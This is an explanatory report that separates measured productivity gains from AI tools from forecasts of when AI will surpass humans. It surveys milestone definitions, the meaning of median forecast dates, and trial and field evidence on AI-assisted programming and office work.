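# Productivity gains from AI tools today and the uncertain date at which AI will surpass humans

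## What is the difference between a productivity gain and AI surpassing humans?

Generative artificial intelligence is software that produces text, computer code, images or sound in response to a request in ordinary language. Most of the AI tools people use at work are built on language models. A developer first trains a language model to predict what comes next in a very large body of text, then trains it to follow instructions and work through problems. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI offers its newest models for spreadsheets, legal assignments and scientific work as well as programming. A coding agent is a language model with access to a computer's files and commands, so it can write code, run it, read the error messages and try again without a person approving each step. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare models with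 each other or with people.

A productivity gain is how much more a person gets done with an AI tool than without it. When the gain is in speed, it is usually measured as uplift, which is the time a job takes without the tool divided by the time it takes with it. The size of this gain is easy to confuse with how soon AI systems will outperform humans across most domains, a point this report calls the crossover.

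### Two comparisons

Suppose a programmer would need an hour to write a function (a small, self-contained piece of code) by hand. With an AI assistant that drafts it in seconds, the job takes twenty minutes, nearly all of them spent reading, testing and correcting the draft, so the uplift is 3x. Now suppose the programmer goes on holiday and leaves the assistant in charge of the whole project, which means finding out what the customer needs, choosing what to build first and noticing that last month's design was a mistake. The project stalls. The assistant made the programmer three times as fast at producing the function, but it has not surpassed the programmer at running projects.

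Suppose a programmer gets H done alone, an AI assistant gets A done alone, and the two get B done together. The productivity gain is B divided by H, while AI surpasses the programmer when A exceeds H. B can grow for years while A stays near zero, as long as the project contains one step that only the programmer can do. Even after A exceeds H, the programmer can still be worth employing, because B may be larger than A.

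The evidence differs too. B and H are both observable today. In a randomised controlled trial, a researcher can randomly choose which programmers get the tool and compare the two groups. The result holds for those people, those tasks and that version of the tool, and may be out of date once the next version comes out. Researchers can also measure A for today's systems, but they cannot measure the date on which A will pass H across most kinds of work. They have to project it by surveying experts, extending trend lines or modelling how AI research might speed itself up.

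A good enough experiment would settle a dispute about present productivity gains, but a dispute about when AI will surpass humans can't be settled until it happens, and perhaps not even then. Around the start of 2026, the commentator Dean Ball suggested that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 was more or less artificial general intelligence (AGI), or at least met OpenAI's definition of it: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, disagreed because people do useful things the model could not yet do, such as managing a profitable vending machine. Anyone could try the model, but much of the disagreement was about what counts as AGI.

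### How forecasters word the crossover

Careful forecasters therefore define their milestone explicitly. One widely used definition comes from a series of surveys of AI researchers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the report on the first survey, defines high-level machine intelligence as the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a late 2023 survey that used the same wording but added instructions to ignore tasks where being human is itself the advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to "Think feasibility, not adoption".

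In the same survey, Grace and colleagues asked a different group about full automation of labour. This arrives "when all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. Occupations consist largely of tasks, so high-level machine intelligence should bring full or nearly full automation of labour with it. Yet the respondents' combined forecasts put the two about seventy years apart, a gap that Grace and colleagues call surprising and do not claim to explain. They suggest that some respondents may have assumed that the question about occupations included physical work or actual adoption, but not assumed this for the question about tasks.

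A narrower definition of AGI comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly polls AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and forecasters with strong records. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that can "outperform the 90th percentile professional human employee in every primarily non-physical occupation". It must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, at no more than five times the cost of the equivalent human labour. The system is compared with professionals as of 2025, so the standard does not rise if people get better at their jobs. For the purposes of the panel's question, AGI has arrived when more than half of the panellists agree that it has.

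The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, mostly avoids the term AGI and uses a series of milestones instead. The lowest one relevant here is the Automated Coder. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) places it at the point where an AI company "would rather lay off all of their human software engineers" than stop using AI for coding. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives a more technical definition, under which a present-day company with the system and no human coders must work as fast as it would with human coders and no AI. The system may use 5% of the company's computing power. In the notation above, A has caught up with H for coding, though engineers might still add something to what the AI can do alone.

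An Automated Coder would write and test every function in the example, but it might still be poor at choosing which functions to write. For AI research, the group calls this skill research taste and treats it separately from coding. It includes choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. A Superhuman AI Researcher has the coding ability and also matches the best human researcher's taste. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places this milestone at roughly the point where a company would choose automated researchers with no humans over the world's best human researchers with no AI.

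Top-Expert-Dominating AI is the higher level, at which AI is "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks". The test is again hypothetical and asks whether the system could fully automate 95% of remote-work jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. It need not do all these jobs at once, but it must be able to do any tenth of them using half of the country's AI computing power.

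In the same scheme, superintelligence exceeds the best humans by a margin "2x greater than the gap between the best humans and the median professional". The AI Futures Project measures these gaps in standard deviations, a measure of spread. If the best person in a field were four standard deviations above the median, a superintelligence would be eight above that person, or twelve above the median. It is hard to see how anyone would measure this directly, and the group says its model converts research ability into general ability only very roughly.

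| Milestone | Limit on cost | Physical work included | Adoption required |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High-level machine intelligence | Cheaper than human workers | Yes | No |
| Full automation of labour | Cheaper than human workers | Yes | No |
| AGI (LEAP panel) | At most five times human cost | No | No, though it must be on sale |
| Automated Coder | 5% of the company's computing power | No | No |
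| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Any tenth of remote jobs on half of US AI computing power | No | No |
| Superintelligence | Resources of a large technology company | No | No |

None of the six requires employers to have handed work over to AI. A forecaster can expect any of them soon and still expect most people to keep their jobs for years afterwards, because diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms and institutions, takes time.

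The thresholds matter at least as much as the rest of the wording. Under "every task", high-level machine intelligence arrives only when AI can do the last task, so one difficult task, such as installing the wiring in a house, can delay the milestone by a decade. Two other definitions exclude the tasks that would otherwise come last. The LEAP definition excludes manual work and allows failure on a tenth of each occupation's tasks, and Top-Expert-Dominating AI leaves out one in twenty remote jobs.

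### Why there may be several dates

The differences between these tests matter mainly because AI's abilities are improving very unevenly. A system that matched people at every task in the same year would pass most of the tests at about the same time.

AI systems are furthest ahead in mathematics. In November 2026, work with Anthropic's Claude produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that dates from 1859. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, mentions in passing that the proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. In the 2023 survey, researchers had expected AI to need about 27 years to solve problems of that class, and to be able to fold laundry within ten.

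These models have been slower to improve at household work. In a benchmark that the testing firm Artificial Analysis released on 25 November 2026, nine leading language models wrote code to steer a simulated humanoid robot. All nine earned full marks for navigating a warehouse. None got any laundry into a washing machine, and together they racked only five dishes in 90 dishwasher trials, according to Laurente-Ticong in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*. The main difficulty was grasping. A general language model is probably not the best controller for a robot hand, so the result is weak evidence about robotics as a whole, but it is decent evidence that being good at proofs does not make a model good at laundry.

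The third case is closer to the programmer's project and is the hardest to interpret. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) divides research work at nearly the same place as the example does. A fixed coding agent writes and runs every experiment, while the model or person under test decides only what to try next and what to conclude from the result. The test used eight machine-learning problems, each with 40 hours on one graphics processor, and the human standard on each was the best attempt from at least two experienced researchers. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average advantage in computing time of 2.3x (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), which means that it typically reached a comparable score in less than half the time the experts' experiments took. It also cost about a thirtieth as much to run.

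People can leave an AI assistant to run a project if it lasts a few days and a person has chosen the goal and the scoring rule. The assistant is less reliable when there is no scoring rule. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave models pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which was better. This question has no answer key, so the benchmark uses the preferences of experienced researchers. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with them on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with 50% by chance and an estimated 77% for human researchers.

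There is some reason to doubt that gap. Each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way, so 60% is hard to tell from guessing. The human figure is also flattering. Researchers' estimated agreement was only 53% before they discussed their disagreements. Baig and colleagues reached 77% after that discussion by keeping only the judgements that researchers held with strong confidence and the pairs whose scores were well apart. That is a sensible way to build a test, but it means that the human lead applies to the clearer cases. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* also objected that neither the people nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. The safest reading is that models already design experiments very well when the results come back quickly as numbers, but that nobody has yet shown them to be good at deciding which research is worth doing.

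The same distinction applies to ordinary programming. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the tasks models complete half the time are around 20 times longer when the result is easy and cheap to check than on a standard set of software tasks. On tasks picked at random from inside AI companies, the length is a half to a third of that on the standard set. Very capable models can also misunderstand the assignment. Mowshowitz writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, much like the assistant in the example, though with a theorem instead of a function.

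If ability is this lopsided, "surpassing humans" is better thought of as a series of dates, some of them already past. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz complains that people who discuss timelines are often talking about different events. The dates could still fall close together. The piece also argues that a Superhuman AI Researcher would soon build whatever was still missing. If that is right, the remaining dates might fall within a year or two of each other, but they might be spread over decades if the missing skills need slow experiments or robots that have to be manufactured.

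### What a median date means

Someone who is unsure when a milestone will be reached can estimate the probability that it will have happened by each year, such as 5% by one year and 20% by a later one. Together, these estimates describe a probability distribution over dates, and the median is the year when the probability reaches 50%. A median of 2050 therefore means that the forecaster thinks the event is as likely to happen before 2050 as after it, not that they predict it will happen in that year.

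Assuming that AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert on the LEAP panel gave a 25% chance that it arrives by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. But the median expert put the chance of AGI before 2100 at only 80%. If we treat the panel as one person, the unconditional chance of AGI by 2050 is half of 80%, or 40%, and it reaches 50% in the later 2050s, more than five years after the conditional date. Newspaper summaries of forecasts rarely mention such conditions.

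Probability distributions over dates also tend to have a long tail of late dates, because there is a limit to how soon an event can happen but almost none to how long it can be delayed. In December 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave a 10% chance of full coding automation by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. The first two dates are five years apart and the last two are more than fifty years apart. This shape is typical, though Lifland has since moved to much earlier dates.

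Researchers have to build such curves from very few survey answers. Grace and colleagues asked each respondent for three pairs of a year and a probability. Half the respondents received the probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and gave the years, while the rest received the years and gave the probabilities. The researchers then fitted each person's three points with a gamma distribution, a smooth curve that starts from zero at the present day and can extend far into the future. Finally, they averaged everyone's curves year by year.

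An average forecast can be misleading when forecasters disagree. Suppose one forecaster is sure the event will happen between 2028 and 2032, and another is sure it will happen between 2070 and 2090. The average probability that the event has happened reaches 50% by 2032 and stays there until 2070. Any year in that gap could serve as the median, even though both forecasters are sure the event won't happen then.

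Another difference is that more data narrows the uncertainty in a productivity estimate but not the spread in a forecast. If a trial finds that programmers with an assistant work 1.5 times as fast, within some margin of error, recruiting more programmers will narrow that margin. The 2023 survey of AI researchers had about four times as many participants as the one before it, so it estimated their average opinion more precisely, but the researchers were no closer to agreeing on when AI would surpass humans.

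## How much do AI tools speed up programming?

Programming suits productivity experiments because developers already record their work in detail. They keep a project's code in a repository, a shared store that logs every saved change, or commit. They propose finished work as a pull request, which a colleague often reviews before merging it into the project. Researchers can therefore count commits and merged pull requests for thousands of people, or time fewer people on particular tasks. The two methods have produced rather different results, and the tools have changed a great deal between studies.

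### The first Copilot experiments

In May and June 2022, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues tested GitHub Copilot, which then suggested lines of code or whole functions as the developer typed (*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, 2023). They hired 95 professional programmers through the freelancing site Upwork and randomly gave 45 of them Copilot. Everyone had to write a simple web server in JavaScript that passed twelve automatic tests, and faster work earned more pay. Thirty-five people in each group finished, taking an average of 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 minutes without it. This is a 55.8% reduction in time, or a speedup of about 2.3x.

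The estimate is imprecise because so few people took part. Its 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that would fit the data, runs from 21% to 89%. The choice of task is a bigger limitation. Participants built a toy server to an exact specification and didn't have to fit it into an existing project or pass code review. Peng and colleagues did not examine code quality, and three of the four worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which makes Copilot. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024), a later trial inside a company, found a smaller gain of about 21%, again on work set for the experiment.

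Three field experiments came closer to ordinary working conditions. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analysed trials that Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer ran in 2022 and 2023, with 4,867 developers in all. Each company chose at random who would get Copilot first, while everyone did their normal jobs. The researchers counted completed pull requests per week.

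At Microsoft, only 8.5% of the developers invited to use Copilot signed up in the first two weeks, and at all three companies 30 to 40% of those with access never tried it. The researchers compared everyone who was invited with everyone who was not, then scaled up the difference to allow for invited developers who didn't use the tool. This avoids the selection effect in comparing users with non-users, since keen programmers might be both quicker to try Copilot and more productive anyway. For example, if an invitation raises the share of users by 40 percentage points and output by 10%, the effect on those who took up the tool is 25%. The method works as long as the invitation affects output only by getting people to use Copilot.

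Cui and colleagues estimate that Copilot raised the number of completed pull requests by 26%, with a standard error of 10.3 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 46%. The estimates were 27% at Microsoft, 18% at Accenture and 54% at the manufacturer, and only Microsoft's was statistically distinguishable from zero. A fourth experiment, which Accenture abandoned after a large layoff, gave an estimated fall of 39%, with a very large margin of error. Including it lowers the combined estimate to 21%. The gains were larger for less experienced developers, as they had been in the freelancer trial.

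### METR's 2025 trial

Writing a toy web server is unlike most programming, and the code probably resembles a lot of the model's training data. Counts of pull requests come from real work, but they can go up merely because people split the same work into smaller pieces. To avoid these problems, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) timed developers on real tasks that the developers themselves had defined beforehand. They reported the results in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a study from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests what advanced AI models can do.

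The 16 developers in the study regularly contributed to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. On average, they had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 commits to it, and the projects had over a million lines of code. Each developer listed bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for each task. Because every developer worked under both conditions, it didn't matter if some were much faster than others.

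The developers completed 246 tasks of about two hours each, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. METR paid them $150 an hour. When they could use AI, they mostly chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in chat assistant and agent, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or 3.7 Sonnet. These models were among the best of early 2025. The developers could also choose not to use AI on a task where it was allowed, so in principle they could have avoided being slowed down. They reported their own working time, including time spent on changes reviewers requested.

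Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (interval 2% to 39%), an uplift of 0.84x. A simple comparison of averages gives a slowdown of 34%, but the tasks in the AI group happened to be a little harder, and Becker and colleagues used the developers' forecasts to correct for this.

The developers and the experts consulted had expected the opposite. Before the study, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterward they still thought it had cut it by 20%. The researchers also described the trial to 34 economics experts and 54 machine learning experts, who predicted reductions of 39% and 38% respectively. The developers forecast fairly well which tasks would take longest, but they misjudged the tool's effect. Nate Rush, one of the researchers, told Davison in *Does AI really make coding faster?* that the study does not fully explain why.

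Becker and colleagues did look for reasons for the slowdown itself. They drew up a list of 21 possible factors and checked them against interviews, surveys, the developers' records and 143 hours of screen recordings that they labelled by hand. They found support for five:

- The developers were too optimistic about AI, and so may have used it when it didn't help.
- They already knew their projects very well. The slowdown was greater on the tasks they knew best.
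- The projects were large and complicated, which developers said made the AI perform worse.
- The output was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported having to make major changes to its code.
- The models lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project worked.

In the recordings, developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but they spent time writing prompts, waiting for responses and reading them. They were also idle slightly more often.

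The researchers found evidence against six other explanations, including cheating, weak models and reliance on one statistical method. Ten others remained unclear. One is inexperience with Cursor, which critics might raise first because only 44% of the developers had used it before. But those who had were slowed down about as much as the rest, and developers showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours of use. Some developers may also have accepted slower work because it took less effort. The study had only 16 developers, so none of these comparisons is very strong.

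The trial is good evidence that early-2025 tools did not help experts much on code they knew well, and that people can be badly wrong about their own speed. It is much weaker evidence about programming in general. Becker and colleagues say their results are consistent with large speed-ups on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

### Why METR distrusts its follow-up

METR began a second study in August 2025, when many developers had moved to more independent coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. METR again assigned each task by coin flip, this time with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks across 143 repositories. Ten developers came from the first trial and 47 were new, some of them from smaller and younger projects.

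METR (2026) published the results in February. With AI, tasks took an estimated 18% less time for the returning developers, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more, and 4% less for the new recruits, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. These estimates are equivalent to uplifts of about 1.2x and 1.04x, but both intervals include zero effect. Taken at face value, the estimates would suggest that the slowdown had gone and that AI now sped some people up modestly.

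METR does not take these results at face value, mainly because a growing number of developers refused to join a study that required them to do half their tasks without AI. They probably gained the most from the tools, so leaving them out lowers the estimated speedup. The pay had also fallen from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to accept working without AI.

Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did join told METR that they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One said they avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. Suppose a developer has two tasks like these and eight others that take 2 hours with or without AI. All ten would take 56 hours without AI and 20 hours with it, a speedup of 2.8x. If the developer submits only the other eight, the trial will measure a speedup of 1x, and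 recruiting thousands more developers who behave the same way will not correct the error.

Some people also finished fewer of the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none. That removes slow work from the comparison group, which again makes AI look less useful than it is.

The time measurements had also become unreliable. A developer might start an agent on one task and work on another while waiting. If three agents work on three tasks during the same hour, the developer could log an hour for each, although only one hour has passed. In the early-2025 trial it was usually clear what someone was working on, but the time spent on a single task is harder to define when several agents are running.

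METR concludes that AI probably sped up these developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that the data are very weak evidence of the size of the increase. It also concludes that its estimate is probably a lower bound. This seems right. Most developers and tasks were still included, which limits the bias, but the missing ones matter a lot if a few tasks account for most of the gain.

This problem existed before coding agents. Microsoft ended its Copilot experiment early, in April 2023, because people in the comparison group had heard about the tools and wanted them. The problem gets worse as the tools improve, because researchers have to pay people more to work without them.

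### Why people report 3x

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics, doctoral students and company founders. The median respondent estimated that AI tools made their work 3x as fast. METR also asked in three different ways how much the tools had increased the value of their work, and the median answers were between 1.4x and 2x.

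The gain in speed differs from the gain in value because people with AI choose different tasks. METR gives the example of a researcher who builds an interactive dashboard because AI makes it quick, though the project hardly needs one. In a hypothetical 40-hour week, this researcher's main job is an analysis that would take all 40 hours without AI but takes 30 with it. The researcher spends the other ten hours on a dashboard that would have taken 80 hours by hand and is worth half as much as the analysis.

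Doing both by hand would have taken 120 hours, so the researcher can truthfully report a speed-up of 3x. But the week produced only 1.5 times as much value as it would have without AI, and the analysis alone was 1.33 times as fast. The 3x figure exaggerates the benefit because it includes 80 hours for building the dashboard by hand, which nobody would have done.

A question about speed can therefore have two correct answers, depending on whether it refers to the tasks people would have done anyway or the tasks they do now. METR suspects that respondents usually mean the second. Speed can also understate the gain if AI lets someone do important work they couldn't do before, but METR expects it to overstate the gain overall.

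Even the value figures may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those who did may well have been unusually interested in AI. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. The researchers also looked into seven people who gave at least two answers of 10x or more. They could inspect the public work of two, and were confident that both had overstated the gain.

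But people do not always overestimate their gains. The freelancers in the 2022 Copilot trial guessed that the tool had made them 35% more productive, far less than the measured difference. Self-reports, including those that AI companies collect from their own staff, therefore can't be corrected by a fixed amount. The trend in the survey may be more informative than the level. The median respondent put their value uplift at 1.3x in March 2025 and 2x in March 2026, and expected 2.5x in March 2027. However, respondents gave the March 2025 figure from memory, and METR's trial had measured a slowdown at about that time.

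### What happens to the extra code

Researchers who cannot persuade people to give up AI can instead study people who start using it. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied Microsoft engineers who began using Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI, two agents that run from a text terminal, in January 2026. They used the output of engineers who used neither tool to predict how many pull requests the adopters would have merged without them. The adopters merged 24% more than predicted, with an interval from 14.5% to 33.7%.

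This is an estimate of what the new agents added, because Microsoft's engineers had already had older versions of Copilot for years. But the adopters had chosen to use the agents, and some may have been about to start a busy period of coding anyway. As a check, Murphy-Hill and colleagues reran the analysis as if the rollout had happened in October 2025, and found no effect. They also compared each engineer's weeks with one another, and found that engineers merged 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days than in weeks when they didn't use one, and 50% more when they used it on five days or more. Some of that must be because people use coding tools most when they have the most code to write. All three researchers work for Microsoft, which sells AI tools and encourages its staff to use them.

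The gain at Microsoft lasted throughout the four-month study. An earlier study by He and colleagues found that the benefit of Cursor in open-source projects was gone by the third month. Murphy-Hill and colleagues suggest that newer tools may explain the difference, or that the earlier averages fell as less enthusiastic users joined. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) notes that code in the Cursor study also became more complex and stayed that way after the extra speed faded. Complex code is harder to change, so part of an early gain can become extra work for the project's maintainers.

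Most of the other drawbacks affect reviewers. Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard analysed data from the software analytics firm Jellyfish on more than 700 companies. According to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*, companies that introduced coding agents produced 30% more lines of code and 23% more pull requests. But the average pull request took 49% longer to merge, and reviewers asked for changes almost twice as often. The rate at which companies closed tasks and larger features on their planning boards did not change by a statistically significant amount.

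It is less clear whether the finished software is worse. Jellyfish, which sells to the companies in question, says of a preliminary version of the Harvard paper that code quality does not seem to be suffering. In Cui and colleagues' Copilot field experiments, reviewers at Microsoft approved pull requests slightly more readily, but at Accenture the share of builds (attempts to turn the code into a working program) that succeeded fell by 17%. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a literature review, cites data on 22,000 developers from another analytics company, Faros AI, in which bugs per developer, review times and incidents per pull request all rose several times faster than individual output. Perhaps reviewers catch most of the additional mistakes in some companies and are overwhelmed in others, but these data aren't enough to tell.

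AI tools increase the amount of code developers write much more than the amount they release. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) matched users of AI tools with similar developers in a sample of more than 100,000 people on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. Tools that complete code as the developer types raised the number of commits by 40%, interactive agents by 140% and autonomous agents by 180%. But MIT Sloan reports that the 180% rise led to only 50% more projects and 30% more releases.

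Lines of code are an even worse guide. IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* reports increases of 741% in lines written, 65% in pull requests and 20% in releases for one type of agent. Demirer and colleagues attribute the smaller increases in pull requests and releases to steps that still depend on people. They also found a moderate rise in new apps in four app marketplaces, but no rise in total app use.

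A developer who starts using an AI tool may also be starting a new project that month, and matching on past behaviour cannot correct for this, so the 180% figure should not be treated like a trial result. This problem is less likely to account for the drop from 180% to 30%, since both figures describe the same developers over the same period. The drop helps explain how a programmer can truthfully report writing code several times faster when nobody at their company notices new features arriving sooner.

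### The tools of late 2026

METR's follow-up is probably still the most recent randomised trial of experienced developers doing their own work, and its participants used tools that are now about a year old. Models have improved a great deal since then, but that doesn't show that developers get more done with each improvement. A chance political event in June 2026 allowed one researcher to study whether they do.

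On June 12, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a US export control directive forced the company to withdraw the model for 19 days. Most of its users went back to Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 10.8 percentage points lower on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of programming tasks. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) followed 297 Fable 5 users on GitHub through the suspension and compared them with 8,908 developers who used only Opus 4.8. Access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (interval −1.4 to +4.3). Across six other model upgrades, developers who switched merged 2.4% more pull requests per week than those who did not (interval −4.9% to +10.2%).

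The title claims more than this. The merge rate was already above 90%, so it had little room to rise. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, the people who wrote them merged 95% themselves, usually within half an hour, so a merge showed only that the author was satisfied. Hua did not measure how long the work took. After Fable 5 came back, its users named it in only 27% of their pull requests, which would dilute any effect. And because everyone in the study used a strong coding agent throughout, the results don't show how much faster they were than people without AI.

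It is still plausible, as Hua proposed, that developers mostly hand over tasks the older model could already do, so a better model adds little until they trust it with harder ones. Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, found this habit among experienced developers, who thought agents suited simple, well-described tasks and checked everything the agents produced. If Hua is right, some of the gain from the models of late 2026 will appear only after people change how they work.

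A reasonable guess is that current tools raise the value of an experienced developer's week of work on an established project by 1.2x to 2x. The lower figure is close to METR's estimate for its returning developers, which probably understates the effect, and the upper figure comes from self-reports, which probably overstate it. Both describe older tools, so the true figure could now be above 2x. A 10x gain on individual tasks is believable, particularly for new projects and unfamiliar code, but nobody has shown a gain that large in a whole team's output of finished software.

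## How much do AI tools speed up writing and other office work?

Office work is harder to measure than programming because it doesn't produce commits to count or code to test. Researchers usually give everyone the same assignment and have experts grade the results, or they study a job such as customer support, where the employer already counts finished work. The measured gains range from almost nothing to nearly double the speed, and much of that variation comes from the choice of task.

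### The founding experiments

*Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, by Noy and Zhang, describes an online experiment from early 2023, about two months after ChatGPT's release. The 453 participants were college-educated professionals, including marketers, grant writers, data analysts and managers. Each did two writing tasks typical of their occupation, such as a press release or a delicate email, the first without help. Before the second, a randomly chosen half signed up for ChatGPT and were told they could use it. The other half signed up for an unrelated document editor so that both groups had the same interruption. Experienced people in the same occupations graded the work without knowing who had used AI, and most participants earned more money for higher grades.

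On the second task, the comparison group took 27 minutes on average. The ChatGPT group took 11 minutes less, a saving of about 40%, or an uplift of 1.7x, and its grades were 18% higher. The time saving and the grade increase probably both understate the effect of using ChatGPT, because a fifth of the people offered it didn't use it and 10 to 20% of the comparison group did.

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied a real job over a longer period, using data on 5,172 customer-support workers at a large business-software company, most of them in the Philippines. An assistant built on GPT-3 suggested replies during live chats, which the workers could send, edit or ignore. The company introduced it gradually, mainly in late 2020 and early 2021, so the researchers could compare how each worker's output changed after getting the assistant with how output changed over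 the same months among workers without it. Access raised the number of problems resolved per hour by 15%, partly because chats were shorter and workers handled more of them at once. Customer satisfaction barely changed.

Managers chose who got the assistant rather than assigning it at random, and the workers they chose were already resolving 2.0 problems an hour, compared with 1.7 for those who never got it. Comparing each worker with their own earlier record removes that difference, but managers may still have picked people who were about to improve. A pilot with about 50 workers, half of them chosen at random, gave similar results.

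In the third experiment, reported in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) studied how GPT-4, then the most capable model available, affected the work of 758 Boston Consulting Group employees. About half of them worked through 18 parts of a plan to launch a new shoe, from brainstorming ideas to drafting a press release. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 was good at this sort of work. Consultants who had GPT-4 completed 12% more of the parts, took 25% less time and received grades 30 to 34% higher than those without it. A 2023 draft reported a 40% improvement in quality, and summaries still repeat that figure.

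The remaining consultants got a business case designed to be too hard for GPT-4. Solving it required combining a spreadsheet with subtle clues in interview notes. Without AI, 84% of consultants got the right answer, compared with 71% of those given only GPT-4 and 60% of those also given a short introduction to writing prompts. The consultants with AI finished sooner and their answers scored higher for coherence, so a manager who only skimmed the reports might well have preferred a wrong answer.

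This result shows that such tasks exist, but not how common they are, because the researchers revised the case several times to make sure GPT-4 would struggle with it. Newer models may well solve it. The difficulty for users remains as long as a model gets some tasks wrong that look much like the ones it gets right.

### Where the time goes

ChatGPT did most of the writing in Noy and Zhang's experiment. A third of the people offered it said they had submitted its first answer unedited, and those who edited spent about three minutes on average. People who edited for longer didn't get higher grades. In the notation of the programmer example, AI alone (A) already scored higher than the unaided person (H) on these short tasks, and the two together (B) scored no higher than A. In *The impact of GenAI on jobs, productivity and work organization*, a review for the International Labour Organization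 (ILO), Merola, Ernst and colleagues (2026) call this reliance on AI output "passive pasting" and think it may account for much of the time saved in experiments with simple tasks.

The support assistant helped people differently, by passing on the habits of top performers, such as when to ask a clarifying question. Its developer had trained it on past chats and given extra weight to theirs. With the assistant, people with two months' experience did as well as people with more than six months' experience who didn't have it. Less skilled workers also began to write more like their skilled colleagues. Even when the software broke down, people who had been using it were more productive than they had been before it arrived.

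The longer a good draft takes to check, the less time it saves. Suppose a report takes an hour to write by hand, and checking an AI draft takes 20 minutes. If one draft in five is so poor that the writer must start again, the average report takes 32 minutes, an uplift of 1.9x. If the facts are hard to confirm and checking takes 50 minutes, the average rises to 62 minutes, slightly longer than without AI, even though the drafts are no worse. Noy and Zhang expect smaller savings in jobs that require precise facts, which their tasks did not. The consultants who trusted GPT-4's wrong answer saved time by checking too little.

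### Do weaker workers gain most?

All three founding experiments found larger gains for weaker workers. People who had done badly on Noy and Zhang's first task got better grades with ChatGPT and also saved time, while those who had done well only saved time. The correlation between a person's two grades was 0.41 in the comparison group but 0.14 among those offered ChatGPT, so being a good writer mattered much less, as one would expect if most people submit much the same draft. At the software company, less skilled support workers resolved 30% more problems per hour, while the best gained little speed and their chats became slightly worse.

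The consulting figures are weaker evidence. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) reports that the bottom half of consultants improved by 31% with AI and the top half by 11%. But these figures compare how consultants did on a first task, without AI, and on a different second task, with AI. Some of the bottom half had just done unusually badly on the first task and would have done better on the second even without AI. The reverse is true for some of the top half, so the real difference between the two groups' gains is probably smaller.

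A much larger trial has since confirmed the pattern for customer support. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed a four-week experiment in early 2024 at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. The company randomly gave an AI assistant to about half of 5,940 support workers with less than a year in the job. The assistant suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it. Access shortened the average chat by only 1.1%, or about six seconds, and raised customers' ratings slightly. It had no detectable effect on how many customers came back with the same problem within three days. The gains were small partly because workers used the suggestions in only about a fifth of their chats.

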